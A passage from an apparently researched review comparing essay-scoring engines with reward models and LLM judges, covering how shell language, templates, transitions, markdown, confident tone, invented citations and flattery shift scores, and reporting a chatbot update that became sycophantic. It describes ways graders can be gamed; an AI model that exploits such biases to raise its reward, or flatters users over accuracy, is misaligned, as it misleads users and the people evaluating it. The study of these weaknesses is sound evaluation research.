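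Shell language could exploit this difference. Suppose it gives an essay 80 extra words, a clear opening and a recognisable conclusion, but the student never gives a reason for the position taken. A weighted sum can give credit for all three additions. A rater who follows the rule "no reason, no more than 3" will ignore them once the essay has reached a 3. (The rule is invented, but scoring guides often describe levels in similar terms.)

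Some evidence suggests that shell language was common where e-rater and people disagreed. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a test-preparation blog post, quotes a 2018 ETS report in which raters found that shell language and text from the question were prevalent in GRE essays from China. E-rater had scored essays from mainland China higher than people did. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes suggested that the cause might be memorised passages taught by coaching schools, which people would mark down if they recognised them, but the researchers had not tested this.

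### Templates in the Pearson Test of English

A template goes further than shell language by supplying almost the whole essay, with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the internet that has about 225 words of fixed text and four gaps. If a student put three words in each gap, about 95% of the essay would come from the template.

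The template's fixed text includes "however", "besides", "thus" and "hence", and its last sentence begins "In view of the arguments outlined above". It also has rare words such as "preponderant" and varied sentence patterns. Samant and colleagues explain that templates are meant to supply the features of a high-scoring essay, including few errors, though this one contains the phrase "such an essential attributes". Because a template also adds length, vocabulary and organisation, we can't tell whether the transitions contribute to any gain. The study also doesn't measure how much templates raise scores.

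Experts labelled 319 responses to the Pearson Test of English as having little or no templated text, some, or a lot. Samant and colleagues then built a detector that compares each response with the question and a list of known templates. It cuts the templates into smaller pieces to catch students who combine several, and it tolerates small changes in wording. It estimates whether a response is heavily templated from the number and percentage of words that match neither the question nor the templates.

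They trained the detector on 213 responses and tested it on the other 106. It flagged 32 of the test responses, all of which the experts had labelled as heavily templated, so its precision was 100%. But it missed 23 of the 55 heavily templated responses, so its recall was only 58%. Some of those it missed used templates that weren't on the list.

Perfect precision on 32 responses is encouraging, but a detector that is wrong about 9% of the responses it flags would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of getting 32 right in a row. Precision also depends on how common templates are, and more than half of the 319 responses were heavily templated. If only 5% of 10,000 responses were heavily templated and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would correctly flag about 291 and wrongly flag 95, a precision of 75%. Pearson addresses this risk by adjusting the detector on recent responses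 and having people check a sample of those it flags.

People don't always agree on what counts as templated, either. In a separate exercise, 4,000 responses were each read twice and labelled as templated or not, and the two labels matched 77% of the time. Chance would produce about 59% agreement, given how often the templated label was used in each reading. Raters disagree partly because they often give the student the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same wording in several responses.

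Students also change their templates. After Pearson introduced the detector, its detection rate fell steadily, and online forums began to warn that the test had "banned templates". Each update to the detector raised the rate again until students switched to new wording. Some of the newer advice is to write about the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in the added text. A student who follows it has to write more English and rely less on the template.

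### Do human readers reward connectives?

Human raters are supposed to reward good transitions. Under the GMAT scoring guide that Burstein and colleagues quote, a top-scoring analysis of an argument organises ideas logically and connects them "with clear transitions". Credit for a connective is therefore legitimate when the word helps a reader follow the reasoning, but construct-irrelevant when a grader gives it for the word alone, whether or not the statements are related in the way the word indicates.

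Perelman quotes a 1983 account by Kenneth Bruffee of people reading placement essays at Brooklyn College. They found a whole batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph, and immediately took this as a sign of test preparation. Perelman says that an essay engine would reward the pattern rather than treat it as a sign of test preparation, but he doesn't report testing this. In the quoted passage, Bruffee doesn't say what marks the essays received.

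The readers had the advantage of seeing many similar essays together. A rater who saw only one might have noticed the repetition within it, or might have taken the connectives as a clumsy but honest attempt at coherence, a reaction that the experience of Pearson's raters makes plausible. How much people dislike formulaic transitions may therefore depend on how often they have seen the formula, as well as on how badly it fits the essay.

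### Transition words in chatbot responses

There appears to be no controlled test of whether transition words raise scores from reward models and LLM judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include transitions in their comparison with human readers. Stock phrases that announce careful reasoning can mislead an LLM judge into accepting a wrong answer, but they differ from transition words, which connect statements.

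Counterfactual pairs would be harder to make for transitions than for typos, because a connective can change what a text means. In "The bridge passed its inspection in May. It collapsed in June", starting the second sentence with "However" marks the collapse as unexpected, and a reader might reasonably prefer that version. A useful test would also include a version with "Therefore", which wrongly presents the collapse as a result of passing the inspection. A grader that raised the score equally for both words would be rewarding the presence of a connective, since only "However" fits.

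## Do five-paragraph essays and bulleted lists score higher?

Five-paragraph essays score higher in e-rater because one of its features measures how closely an essay follows that form. Most reward models and LLM judges in recent tests also give higher scores to responses with lists or markdown (plain-text marks that display as headers, bold type and lists), although no formula adds points for them. It is less clear how far human readers also prefer such formatting.

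### How e-rater counts the parts of an essay

A five-paragraph essay opens with an introduction that states a thesis, makes and supports one point in each of three body paragraphs, and ends with a conclusion. Attali and Burstein (2004), in *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0*, explain how e-rater turns this plan into a number. Software labels sentences as background, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. An unbroken run of sentences with the same label makes one element. E-rater then counts the elements that belong to the plan:

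organisation = thesis + main points + supporting ideas + conclusion − 8

An essay with a thesis, three main points, three supporting ideas and a conclusion has all eight elements and scores 0, while an essay with none of them scores −8. Main points beyond the third add nothing to the score, background never counts, and a supporting idea counts only if it comes directly after a main point.

Attali and Burstein called this feature "development" in 2004. In 2006 they called it "organization" and used "development" for a second feature, the average number of words per element.

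A student essay in the 2006 paper shows how the counting works. The student argues that people should choose their own goals in life, and the essay has a thesis, two main points and a conclusion. A story about an unhappy doctor who became a teacher comes directly after the second main point, so it counts as support. Only an irrelevant sentence follows the first main point. The essay therefore has five elements and scores −3, which was also the average in the 2004 data. To reach 0, the student would have to support the first point and add a third point with its own support.

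The same essay shows that elements are different from paragraphs. The student wrote four paragraphs, which the labels divide into nine runs of sentences, of which five count. Perelman describes organisation as, in practice, the number of parts in an essay, but those parts are elements, not paragraphs. Starting new paragraphs more often would add elements only if the breaks changed how the software labelled the sentences. Two consecutive paragraphs that support the same point would count as one element.

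This difference may partly explain why Page found almost no correlation between teachers' marks and the number of paragraphs (.06). In the ten sets of essays that Attali and Burstein analysed in 2004, organisation correlated with human scores at .51 to .67. On average, essays with the top human score lacked only 15% as many elements of the plan as essays with the bottom score. An essay can lack at most eight elements, so the top essays lacked at most 1.2 on average.

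### How much is the form worth?

Organisation had the largest weight in all ten sets, with an average of 26%. Average element length came second with 14%, and no other feature averaged more than 10%.

The two features pull against each other when an essay's length stays the same, because dividing the same words among more elements makes each element shorter. Take two essays of 280 words. One develops a single argument at length, with a thesis, a main point, support and a conclusion. The other gives three brief reasons and has all eight elements. The contributions below are the average weights multiplied by each essay's distance from the average essay, in standard deviations:

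| | One developed argument | Three brief reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Elements that count | 4 | 8 |
| Organisation score | −4 | 0 |
| Average element length | 70 words | 35 words |
| Contribution of organisation | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| Contribution of element length | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Total | +0.01 | +0.26 |

The essay with three brief reasons leads by 0.25. After e-rater stretches the scores (again assuming a factor of 2.2), the lead would be about half a point out of six. The essays have the same number of words, so this gain comes entirely from the arrangement. The gain stops at eight elements, because a ninth would earn no more credit for organisation and would shorten the average element.

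These features probably get part of their weight by standing in for essay length. Element length correlated only weakly with human scores, at .08 to .25, but got the second-largest weight, probably because when two essays have the same number of elements, the one with longer elements is the longer essay. A regression that includes both the number of elements and their length can therefore reconstruct much of an essay's length, which is Perelman's main complaint. Length itself correlated with human scores at .71 to .83, more strongly than any other feature, but Attali and Burstein had left it out when fitting these weights.

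They also tried adding length as a separate feature with a fixed weight of 20%. On one type of GMAT essay, this raised agreement with human raters only from .42 to .46 on kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The small gain suggests that the other features already captured most of the information in length.

### Does the form deserve this much credit?

Attali and Burstein took the plan from Criterion, ETS's software for teaching writing, which recommends it to developing writers. The plan suits novices because it helps them remember to give reasons and back them up, and an essay with no thesis or no support usually has a real problem. It suits other writers less well. A GMAT candidate who examines one strong argument and answers objections to it may write a better essay than someone who lists three thin reasons, but will get less credit for organisation. Attali and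 Burstein acknowledge that their score is only one possible use of the labelled elements.

The large weight comes from a regression on human scores, so it doesn't show whether adding the missing elements would raise a rater's mark or how important writing experts would consider structure.

In *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) asked two committees of writing experts to set e-rater's weights for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of American school pupils. The committees' first weights were notably closer to each other than to the weights set by regression. Bennett and Ben-Simon then showed one committee the regression weights, and its members moved their own towards them. The other committee didn't see the regression weights, and its version of e-rater gave lower scores on average than human raters did and matched their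 scores exactly much less often than the regression version did.

This may mean that the experts value qualities that ordinary raters reward less, or that e-rater's features poorly measure the qualities the experts had in mind. For example, an expert could consider organisation very important but object to measuring it by counting elements. As a compromise, Bennett and Ben-Simon recommend that experts start from the regression's weights and adjust them only somewhat. That keeps the scores close to human ones, but also keeps most of whatever credit human raters give for the wrong reasons.

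### Lists in chatbot responses

Preference models can reward the layout itself, whereas e-rater gives credit for the role each sentence plays in an essay. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave an early account of preference models rewarding layout in *From Lists to Emojis*. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, the paper showed that preferences for lists, emojis and other stylistic marks are pervasive in these models and that training a chatbot can easily amplify them.

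A simple example shows how training could amplify the use of lists. Suppose a chatbot uses lists in 20% of its responses. Developers generate four responses to each question and train the chatbot to write like the one with the highest reward. If a response with a list always beats one without, the winner has a list whenever at least one of the four does, which happens 59% of the time. If the chatbot learned to match the winners perfectly, it would use lists in 59% of its responses after one round and 97% after a second. Real responses also differ in quality, so the change would be slower.

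Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of the counterfactual pairs they built, the highest rate for any of the five cues. But the human majority preferred it equally often. Miscalibration was the lowest of the five, though the paper reports it as about 15% in one place and 12.6% in another.

Most of this agreement comes from a shared general preference for structure. People preferred the plainer version in about ten of the 95 pairs with a clear human majority. Going by the miscalibration figures, a typical reward model picked out three or four of those ten. Chance alone would give one, so the models had some ability to recognise the exceptions, but they missed most of them.

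Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models to favour lists less. The models' disagreement with human readers then rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The rise could be noise, but it doesn't suggest that the original models favoured lists more than these readers did.

The 89.5% counts only the majority vote among the three readers of each pair, which makes the preference for structure look stronger than it was among individual readers. The reported agreement rate of 80.7% means that the readers were unanimous on 40 of the 95 pairs and split two to one on the other 55. The structured version must therefore have received between 70% and 77% of the individual votes.

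### The same answer with and without markdown

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The pairs answered 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown, so a judge with no preference would score 0 and one that always chose markdown would score +1.

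A second set of 50 pairs measured the preference for longer answers in the same way. The longer versions averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the originals, and the added text was mostly filler. The last column below shows how often each judge chose markdown on 30 of the markdown pairs, which two people also judged.

| Grader | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Markdown chosen on 30 pairs |
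|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human readers | – | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges clearly favoured markdown. Soumik says this preference was substantially stronger than the preference about length in every judge, but Llama favoured longer answers slightly more than it favoured markdown. The order of the answers hardly mattered. When both answers were identical, no judge favoured either position by more than 0.04.

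The judges could also tell when extra length was useful. Another 25 pairs each matched a complete answer with a copy missing about 60% of its text, and the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

The human comparison is much weaker evidence than the tests of the judges. It had two readers, Soumik and a volunteer, who together chose markdown 57% of the time. One chose it in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, and they agreed on only 16 of the 30 pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked "Response 1" every time.

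Soumik estimates a margin of error of about 13 points on the 57%. Even at 70%, people would choose markdown far less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Llama chose prose in just one of the 30 pairs. Its markdown rate of 73% is close to the upper limit for people only because it declared many ties, which the human readers never did.

The judges also seem to have favoured markdown more on these 30 pairs than on the full set. On Soumik's scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.94 on the 30 pairs, compared with +0.76 overall, and Llama scored +0.70, compared with +0.40. The gap between judges and people may therefore be smaller on typical pairs. It may also have changed with newer models, since Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025.

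### Why do the two studies disagree about readers?

The two studies report similar results for models. Assuming no ties, a skew of 89.5% equals +0.79 on Soumik's scale, close to the scores of the two Gemini judges. The studies differ mainly in their results for people, who preferred the structured version in about 90% of pairs in one study and chose markdown 57% of the time in the other.

Much of that gap comes from how the researchers counted votes. The 90% is a share of majority decisions, while the 57% is a share of individual choices. The comparable figure from Bharadwaj and colleagues is 70% to 77% of individual votes, which leaves a gap of 13 to 20 points. Soumik's check had only two readers, so chance could explain a good part of that.

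The pairs also differed in what they changed, and Soumik's came closer to changing the layout alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer "more structured" and change nothing else. It could do this by adding bullets, but also by grouping related points, putting them in a better order or writing headings that summarise them. Readers may therefore have been rewarding better organisation as well as layout.

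The questions and instructions may have mattered too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, many of which probably suit a list. A fifth of Soumik's questions were requests for creative writing, where headers and bullets are rarely useful. The online workers in the earlier study also had instructions to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their choices in detail, and "It's easier to read as a list" is an easy justification to give.

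In the data used to train the reward models, the structured response was labelled the better one in 65.5% of pairs where only one response was structured. The responses in those pairs differed in many other ways, but the figure falls between the other two estimates. Most plausibly, people moderately prefer structured responses, choosing them perhaps 60% to 75% of the time, while many preference models choose them almost every time. If so, it is reasonable for the models to favour structure, but they make too few exceptions.

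### When does structure help a reader?

The preference for markdown among Soumik's five judges varied by topic. It averaged +0.76 on factual questions and +0.71 on mathematics, but only +0.06 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45) and, slightly, for coding (−0.15). Soumik suggests that headers, lists and code blocks are more useful in technical answers than in stories, so the judges may partly be responding to a real advantage.

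That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify such a strong preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 of their comparisons on mathematics, and at least some short answers in mathematics should be just as clear in prose. Soumik doesn't report human choices by topic, which would be the natural way to check.

Structure deserves credit when the layout matches how the ideas are related. Numbered steps help someone assemble a desk, because the order matters and the reader has to keep finding their place. A table helps someone compare three phones on price and battery life. Bullets work badly for a chain of causes. Three bullets reading "late rains", "failed harvest" and "cattle sales" leave the reader to work out the connection, which a sentence can state: "The rains came late, so the harvest failed, and farmers had to sell their cattle."

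Such a list can still look more thorough than prose. Bharadwaj and colleagues show two responses to a question about how researchers have studied the clarifying questions a program asks when a request is unclear. One response describes particular kinds of model and how researchers adapt them. The other has eight labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little detail under any of them. Most human raters chose the first response, but the preference model chose the second. Bharadwaj and colleagues meant this pair to test vagueness, but the responses also differ in layout, so the labels may have contributed to the model's choice.

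E-rater can make a similar mistake. If it labels a single sentence as support, that sentence completes the pair for its main point just as a full paragraph of evidence would. The paragraph scores higher only on element length, which has about half the weight of organisation.

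## Do confident tone and flattery raise the score?

Flattery raises the score from LLM judges, at least when the user has stated an opinion. These judges often give an answer a lower score if it includes "I'm not sure, but". Adding "I'm confident that" doesn't help, and a plain statement scores best. Essay engines that count features don't detect flattery or confidence, although one of Page's colleagues tried to measure something close to confidence in the 1960s.

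### Opinionated and vague essays

Jack Hiller made lists of opinionated and vague words and phrases and used them to analyse essays. Page reports that human judges tended to give lower ratings to essays with more of either kind, as Hiller had predicted, but gives no figures.

Opinionated wording isn't always confident. A list of opinion words could cover both "Everyone knows zoos are cruel", which sounds certain, and "I think zoos are cruel", which is a mild hedge. The correlation also doesn't show that deleting such phrases would raise the mark. Teachers may dislike the phrases, or pupils who rely on them may give fewer reasons, and an essay without reasons would get a low mark even if "I think" were deleted.

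Neither Page's 30 counts nor e-rater's ten features measure confidence, so a bolder tone can change those scores only by changing something else they measure. Cutting "it seems to me that" from ten sentences shortens an essay by 50 words, which lowers the score in both programs, but it also raises the average word length, which increases the score.

### Why assertive answers seem more accurate

People may reward confidence because they notice fewer errors in a confident answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five chatbots hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the topic. The chatbots summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Separate groups of online workers rated the responses' quality, marked their errors and rated their assertiveness. The researchers also checked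 a sample for errors themselves.

The workers generally overlooked some factual errors, and they overlooked more in the assertive responses. The cautious tone led them to report more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims.

Assertiveness correlated at .68 with rated quality, but Hosking and colleagues point out that assertive responses might actually be better, or good responses might seem more assertive. The hidden instructions provide a better test. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest-rated responses. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In a related analysis, refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault, so some of the lower ratings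 for caution were due to refusals.

The same analysis found that factual errors affected quality ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour assertive responses even when they contain mistakes. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other chatbots at the same level of rated quality, though a result from one model can't establish that the preference data was the cause.

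### Stated confidence and reward models

Reward models favoured high stated confidence in at least one direct test. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) used RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a better and a worse response. The researchers compared two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score added and the other with a low score, from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was the better or the worse one.

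These counterfactual pairs are unusually clean because only the number differs. They also show that the preference can't be a reward for honest confidence, since a wrong answer should have a low score.

A reward for honesty would look different. Suppose a chatbot states a confidence c between 0 and 1 and receives

reward = 1 − (c − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 earns 1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²), or 0.76 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.60. A reward model that simply favours higher numbers makes 1 the best choice, however often the chatbot is wrong.

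Newer reward models vary more. *One Bias After Another* added the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" to responses instead of numbers, because some reward models favoured particular numbers on a rating scale, which could also have affected the earlier test. The researchers checked whether each model preferred higher labels on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Two models built on Llama 8B already did so to a fair extent. In three models, the preferred labels matched correctness significantly better after the researchers removed an internal preference for high confidence. That preference had apparently hidden part of the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

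### LLM judges and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) is the fullest test of how hedging affects LLM judges. In its main task, a judge saw a factual question, the correct answer and a chatbot's response, and decided whether the response was right. Each response came in a plain version, one with a phrase of certainty such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's correct responses.

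| Judge | Plain | With certainty | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

The hedge did not change whether a response was right, and the judges were given the correct answer. Even so, GPT-4o changed its verdict from "right" to "wrong" on 19% of these responses. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of them. All five judges are now old models.

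Nine people did the same task on 100 responses, with three people reading each version. Their verdicts were correct 87.3% of the time for both plain and confident responses, and 87.0% for hedged ones. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did react to tone, but they had no list of correct answers and had to check the facts themselves. People may rely on tone only when they can't easily check an answer.

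In a second task, the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when neither response had a hedge or a phrase of certainty. Its accuracy fell to 88.3% when the correct response had a hedge, and to 90.9% when the correct response had a phrase of certainty. Accuracy rose to 95.1% when the incorrect response had the phrase of certainty. Such phrases therefore counted slightly against a response, though less than a hedge did.

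This ranking suggests that the reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* may have been penalising low confidence rather than rewarding high confidence. The paper compared identical responses with high and low confidence scores, which leaves both explanations open. Adding a copy with no confidence score would help to separate them.

Hedging can also reverse the ranking of two chatbots. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, plain responses by GPT-4o beat those by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Hedges had hardly affected the same judge's decisions when it was given the correct answers. However, the chatbot comparison included pairs in which both responses were right, and a reader could reasonably prefer the unhedged one. "The first prime number after 50 is 53" is more useful than "I'm not sure,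 but it's 53". The penalty for hedging is clearly a fault when it makes a judge reject a right answer or choose a wrong one.

### Invented citations

A writer can also sound authoritative by citing a source. Earlier researchers found that fake references could sway both LLM judges and people, but most judges in a more recent test reacted the other way. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared seven LLM judges with eight typed decision models. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, which makes them much cheaper to run.

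The researchers used CALM, a collection of bias tests. Each test starts with a better and a worse response to the same question and adds a cue to one of them, or to the instructions. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each cue changed the share of verdicts for the response it was attached to. The last two columns are medians.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges from 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
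|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation on the worse response | +12 | −13 | −22 | −14 |
| Invented citation on the better response | +6 | −14 | −36 | −26 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse response | +17 | 0 | +7 | +15 |
| Padding on the better response | +9 | −4 | −12 | −4 |
| Emotional tone on the better response | −16 | −61 | −68 | −58 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded invented citations. The newer judges penalized them so heavily that their choices depended largely on which response had the citation. The 2026 judges chose the better response 67% of the time when neither response had a citation, 89% when the worse one did, and 31% when the better one did. A test that added citations only to the worse responses would have overstated these judges' accuracy, because they were avoiding the citations.

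Avoiding these citations may not have been a mistake. One of them quotes Nelson Mandela, in an interview on independence and growth, as saying that the last step is for the bird to leave its nest. A careful reader might trust an answer less for including that, and invented quotations did lower the judges' accuracy more than invented books or web addresses. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could settle this. They also had no human readers for comparison, so although citations clearly changed the verdicts, the study can't show whether people would have wanted the same change.

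Claims about popularity are easier to assess, because the claim was simply made up and has no bearing on which response is better. To measure its effect, the researchers sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed by chance:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

If a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when the question is repeated without the cue and 26 when the cue is present, the excess is 16. The popularity claim had an excess of 6 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the LLM judges, but 26 and 27 for two typed decision models built on it. Turning the language model into a decision model, or the way it receives the question, seems to have increased the claim's effect.

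A cue is usually more likely to reverse a close decision than a confident one. In most of the tests, a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Citations and emotional tone on the better response were exceptions and reversed even confident verdicts.

Emotional tone had the largest effect, but the rewrites did more than make answers warmer or sadder. One angry version included the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" Both responses in each pair reached the right answer, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer, so a rude or rambling rewrite could have made it the worse response. A cheerful tone did the least damage but still reversed 44% of a typical 2026 judge's verdicts, so sounding friendly isn't enough to win, at least on mathematics and science questions.

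### Why do preference models like vague answers?

Vague answers avoid commitment without sounding unsure. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a vague answer about the benefits of exercise lists help with weight, better body composition, health and well-being. A specific answer might explain that exercise reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make the specific version about as long as the vague one, so length should explain little of the result.

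The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than the human readers did, and miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with those readers, was above 50%. As with jargon, chance would produce about as much disagreement, so there was little sign that the models' choices depended on whether people would find a broad answer acceptable.

The human readers in both Hiller's study and this one disliked vagueness, but the preference models favour it. An essay engine that gave Hiller's vagueness count a negative weight would therefore disagree with the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so people may penalise them less when labelling training data. A person who finds one false claim in a specific answer has a reason to reject it, but a phrase like "supports health" is too vague to check.

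Hiller's lists might still miss the kind of vagueness in the chatbot's overview. A pupil's vague essay probably has words such as "things" and "sort of", but the overview calls its subject a "multifaceted research area". That phrase sounds precise, and e-rater would give it credit for long words.

### Why flattery doesn't work on essay engines

Flattery can affect a grader only if the grader responds to how a text treats its reader. Page's program could not do this. In the sentence "Your question is brilliant, and I completely agree with you!", it would have counted the words, letters, comma and exclamation mark. Exclamation marks had a small positive weight of .09, but an insult with the same counts would have earned the same credit. None of e-rater's features represents a reader's opinions either, so it cannot reward a writer for agreeing with them.

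Reward models learn from the choices of people, whose opinions can affect what they choose. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing response that agreed with the user over a correct one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery with questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The flattering version of each answer validated the user's view and mirrored their language, without being excessive. The LLM judges chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The human figure comes from 85 pairs and has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

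The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Retraining them to penalise flattery didn't reduce their disagreement with people, so there is no sign that they had favoured it too much.

The test is limited because its questions are matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, so agreeing isn't an error in the way that confirming a false belief would be. The rewrites also combined agreement with compliments, and an LLM judge might respond to only one of these. Finally, the people were reading flattery addressed to someone else, and users could easily like flattery more when the chatbot is praising their own opinions.

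### When people judge answers to their own questions

Participants in Prolific's HUMAINE talk to two anonymous chatbots about whatever they like and choose the better one. *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report, analyses 49,383 votes on 51 models, using a language model's scores for qualities such as flattery and how well the chatbot achieved the user's goal. Prolific recruits people for online studies, including the readers for Hosking and colleagues and most of those for Bharadwaj and colleagues.

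The results below are odds ratios for an advantage of one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1.12 raises an even chance of winning to about 53%. The right-hand column adjusts for how often each chatbot wins overall.

| Advantage | All votes pooled | Adjusted for chatbot strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| More flattering | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Longer | 0.94 | 0.96 |

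People rewarded substance more than flattery, and length didn't help. Prolific also found that wins by the more effective answer when it was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. That ratio leaves out the many votes that fit neither description, and the gap between the two outcomes narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific attributes the narrowing to chatbots becoming more evenly matched, which gives flattery more chances to decide a close contest.

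Confidence had a similar advantage. An answer whose confidence better matched its evidence was slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91. One possible reason is that people prefer answers that commit to a recommendation, a feature that a language model suggested when explaining their choices. But when the researchers scored conversations for a set of such features without revealing the winner, the scores made predictions slightly worse.

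The pooled figure for flattery matters because a reward model normally receives the text of a response but not the name of the chatbot that wrote it, so it can learn the pooled association. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the pooled odds ratio of 1.33 corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.29, compared with 0.11 for the adjusted ratio of 1.12. The reward for flattery would then be about two and a half times as large as users' own liking for flattery justifies.

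Prolific attributes the difference to weak chatbots that happen to be flattering, but this seems to get the direction of the effect wrong. If flattering chatbots usually lost, pooling the votes would make flattery look less successful. A higher pooled figure would normally mean that the chatbots that won more often were also more flattering.

Even the adjusted figure doesn't prove that flattery causes wins, because nobody added flattery to otherwise identical answers. A conversation that goes well may contain more agreement on both sides, which a language model could score as flattery. The effect is also too small to change the rankings much. When Prolific removed the estimated contribution of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new ranking of chatbots correlated at .99 with the old one. But training can turn a small advantage for flattery into consistent flattery, and a ranking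 wouldn't show this change if every chatbot became more flattering together.

The best-known case of a released chatbot becoming too flattering is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings came from the same people the chatbot was flattering, but it is unclear how much they contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once.

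## Can nonsense in the right style still score well?

Nonsense can score very well on essay engines, and in one researcher's tests OpenAI's GPT-5 models also rated it highly. Students who write fluently often have better ideas too, so an ordinary essay could score well because of its style or its ideas. Nonsense has no ideas, so a high score must come from its wording, layout or length.

### Experts try to mislead e-rater

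In *Stumping E-Rater*, an early ETS test of its own scoring engine, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked specialists in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human experts scored the same essays for comparison. According to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, it was easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Writers got inflated scores by repeating the same paragraphs over and over, varying sentence structure, and using cue words and sophisticated vocabulary.

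Repetition probably worked because e-rater used raw totals at the time. Ten copies of a paragraph containing "for example" would have added ten cue words to the count. The topic score could also have risen if the engine still used the 1998 prototype's formula. Under that formula, an essay with two arguments that each score 4 gets (8 + 2) / 3, or 3.3. Five copies contain ten such arguments and get (40 + 10) / 11, or 4.5.

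The specialists found it harder to make a score unfairly low than unfairly high. This is probably because they could always add another long word or transition to raise a score, but to lower one unfairly they had to write a good essay without the features that good essays usually have.

ETS changed later versions of e-rater to flag this kind of repetition, the simplest trick, and send the essay straight to human raters. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report the change in a chapter also called *Stumping e-rater*.

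### The BABEL generator

Defenders of essay engines argued that experts could fool them but students could not. Perelman decided to test this with a computer program less intelligent than any student. In 2014, he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard met once a week for four weeks to build the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language generator, or BABEL.

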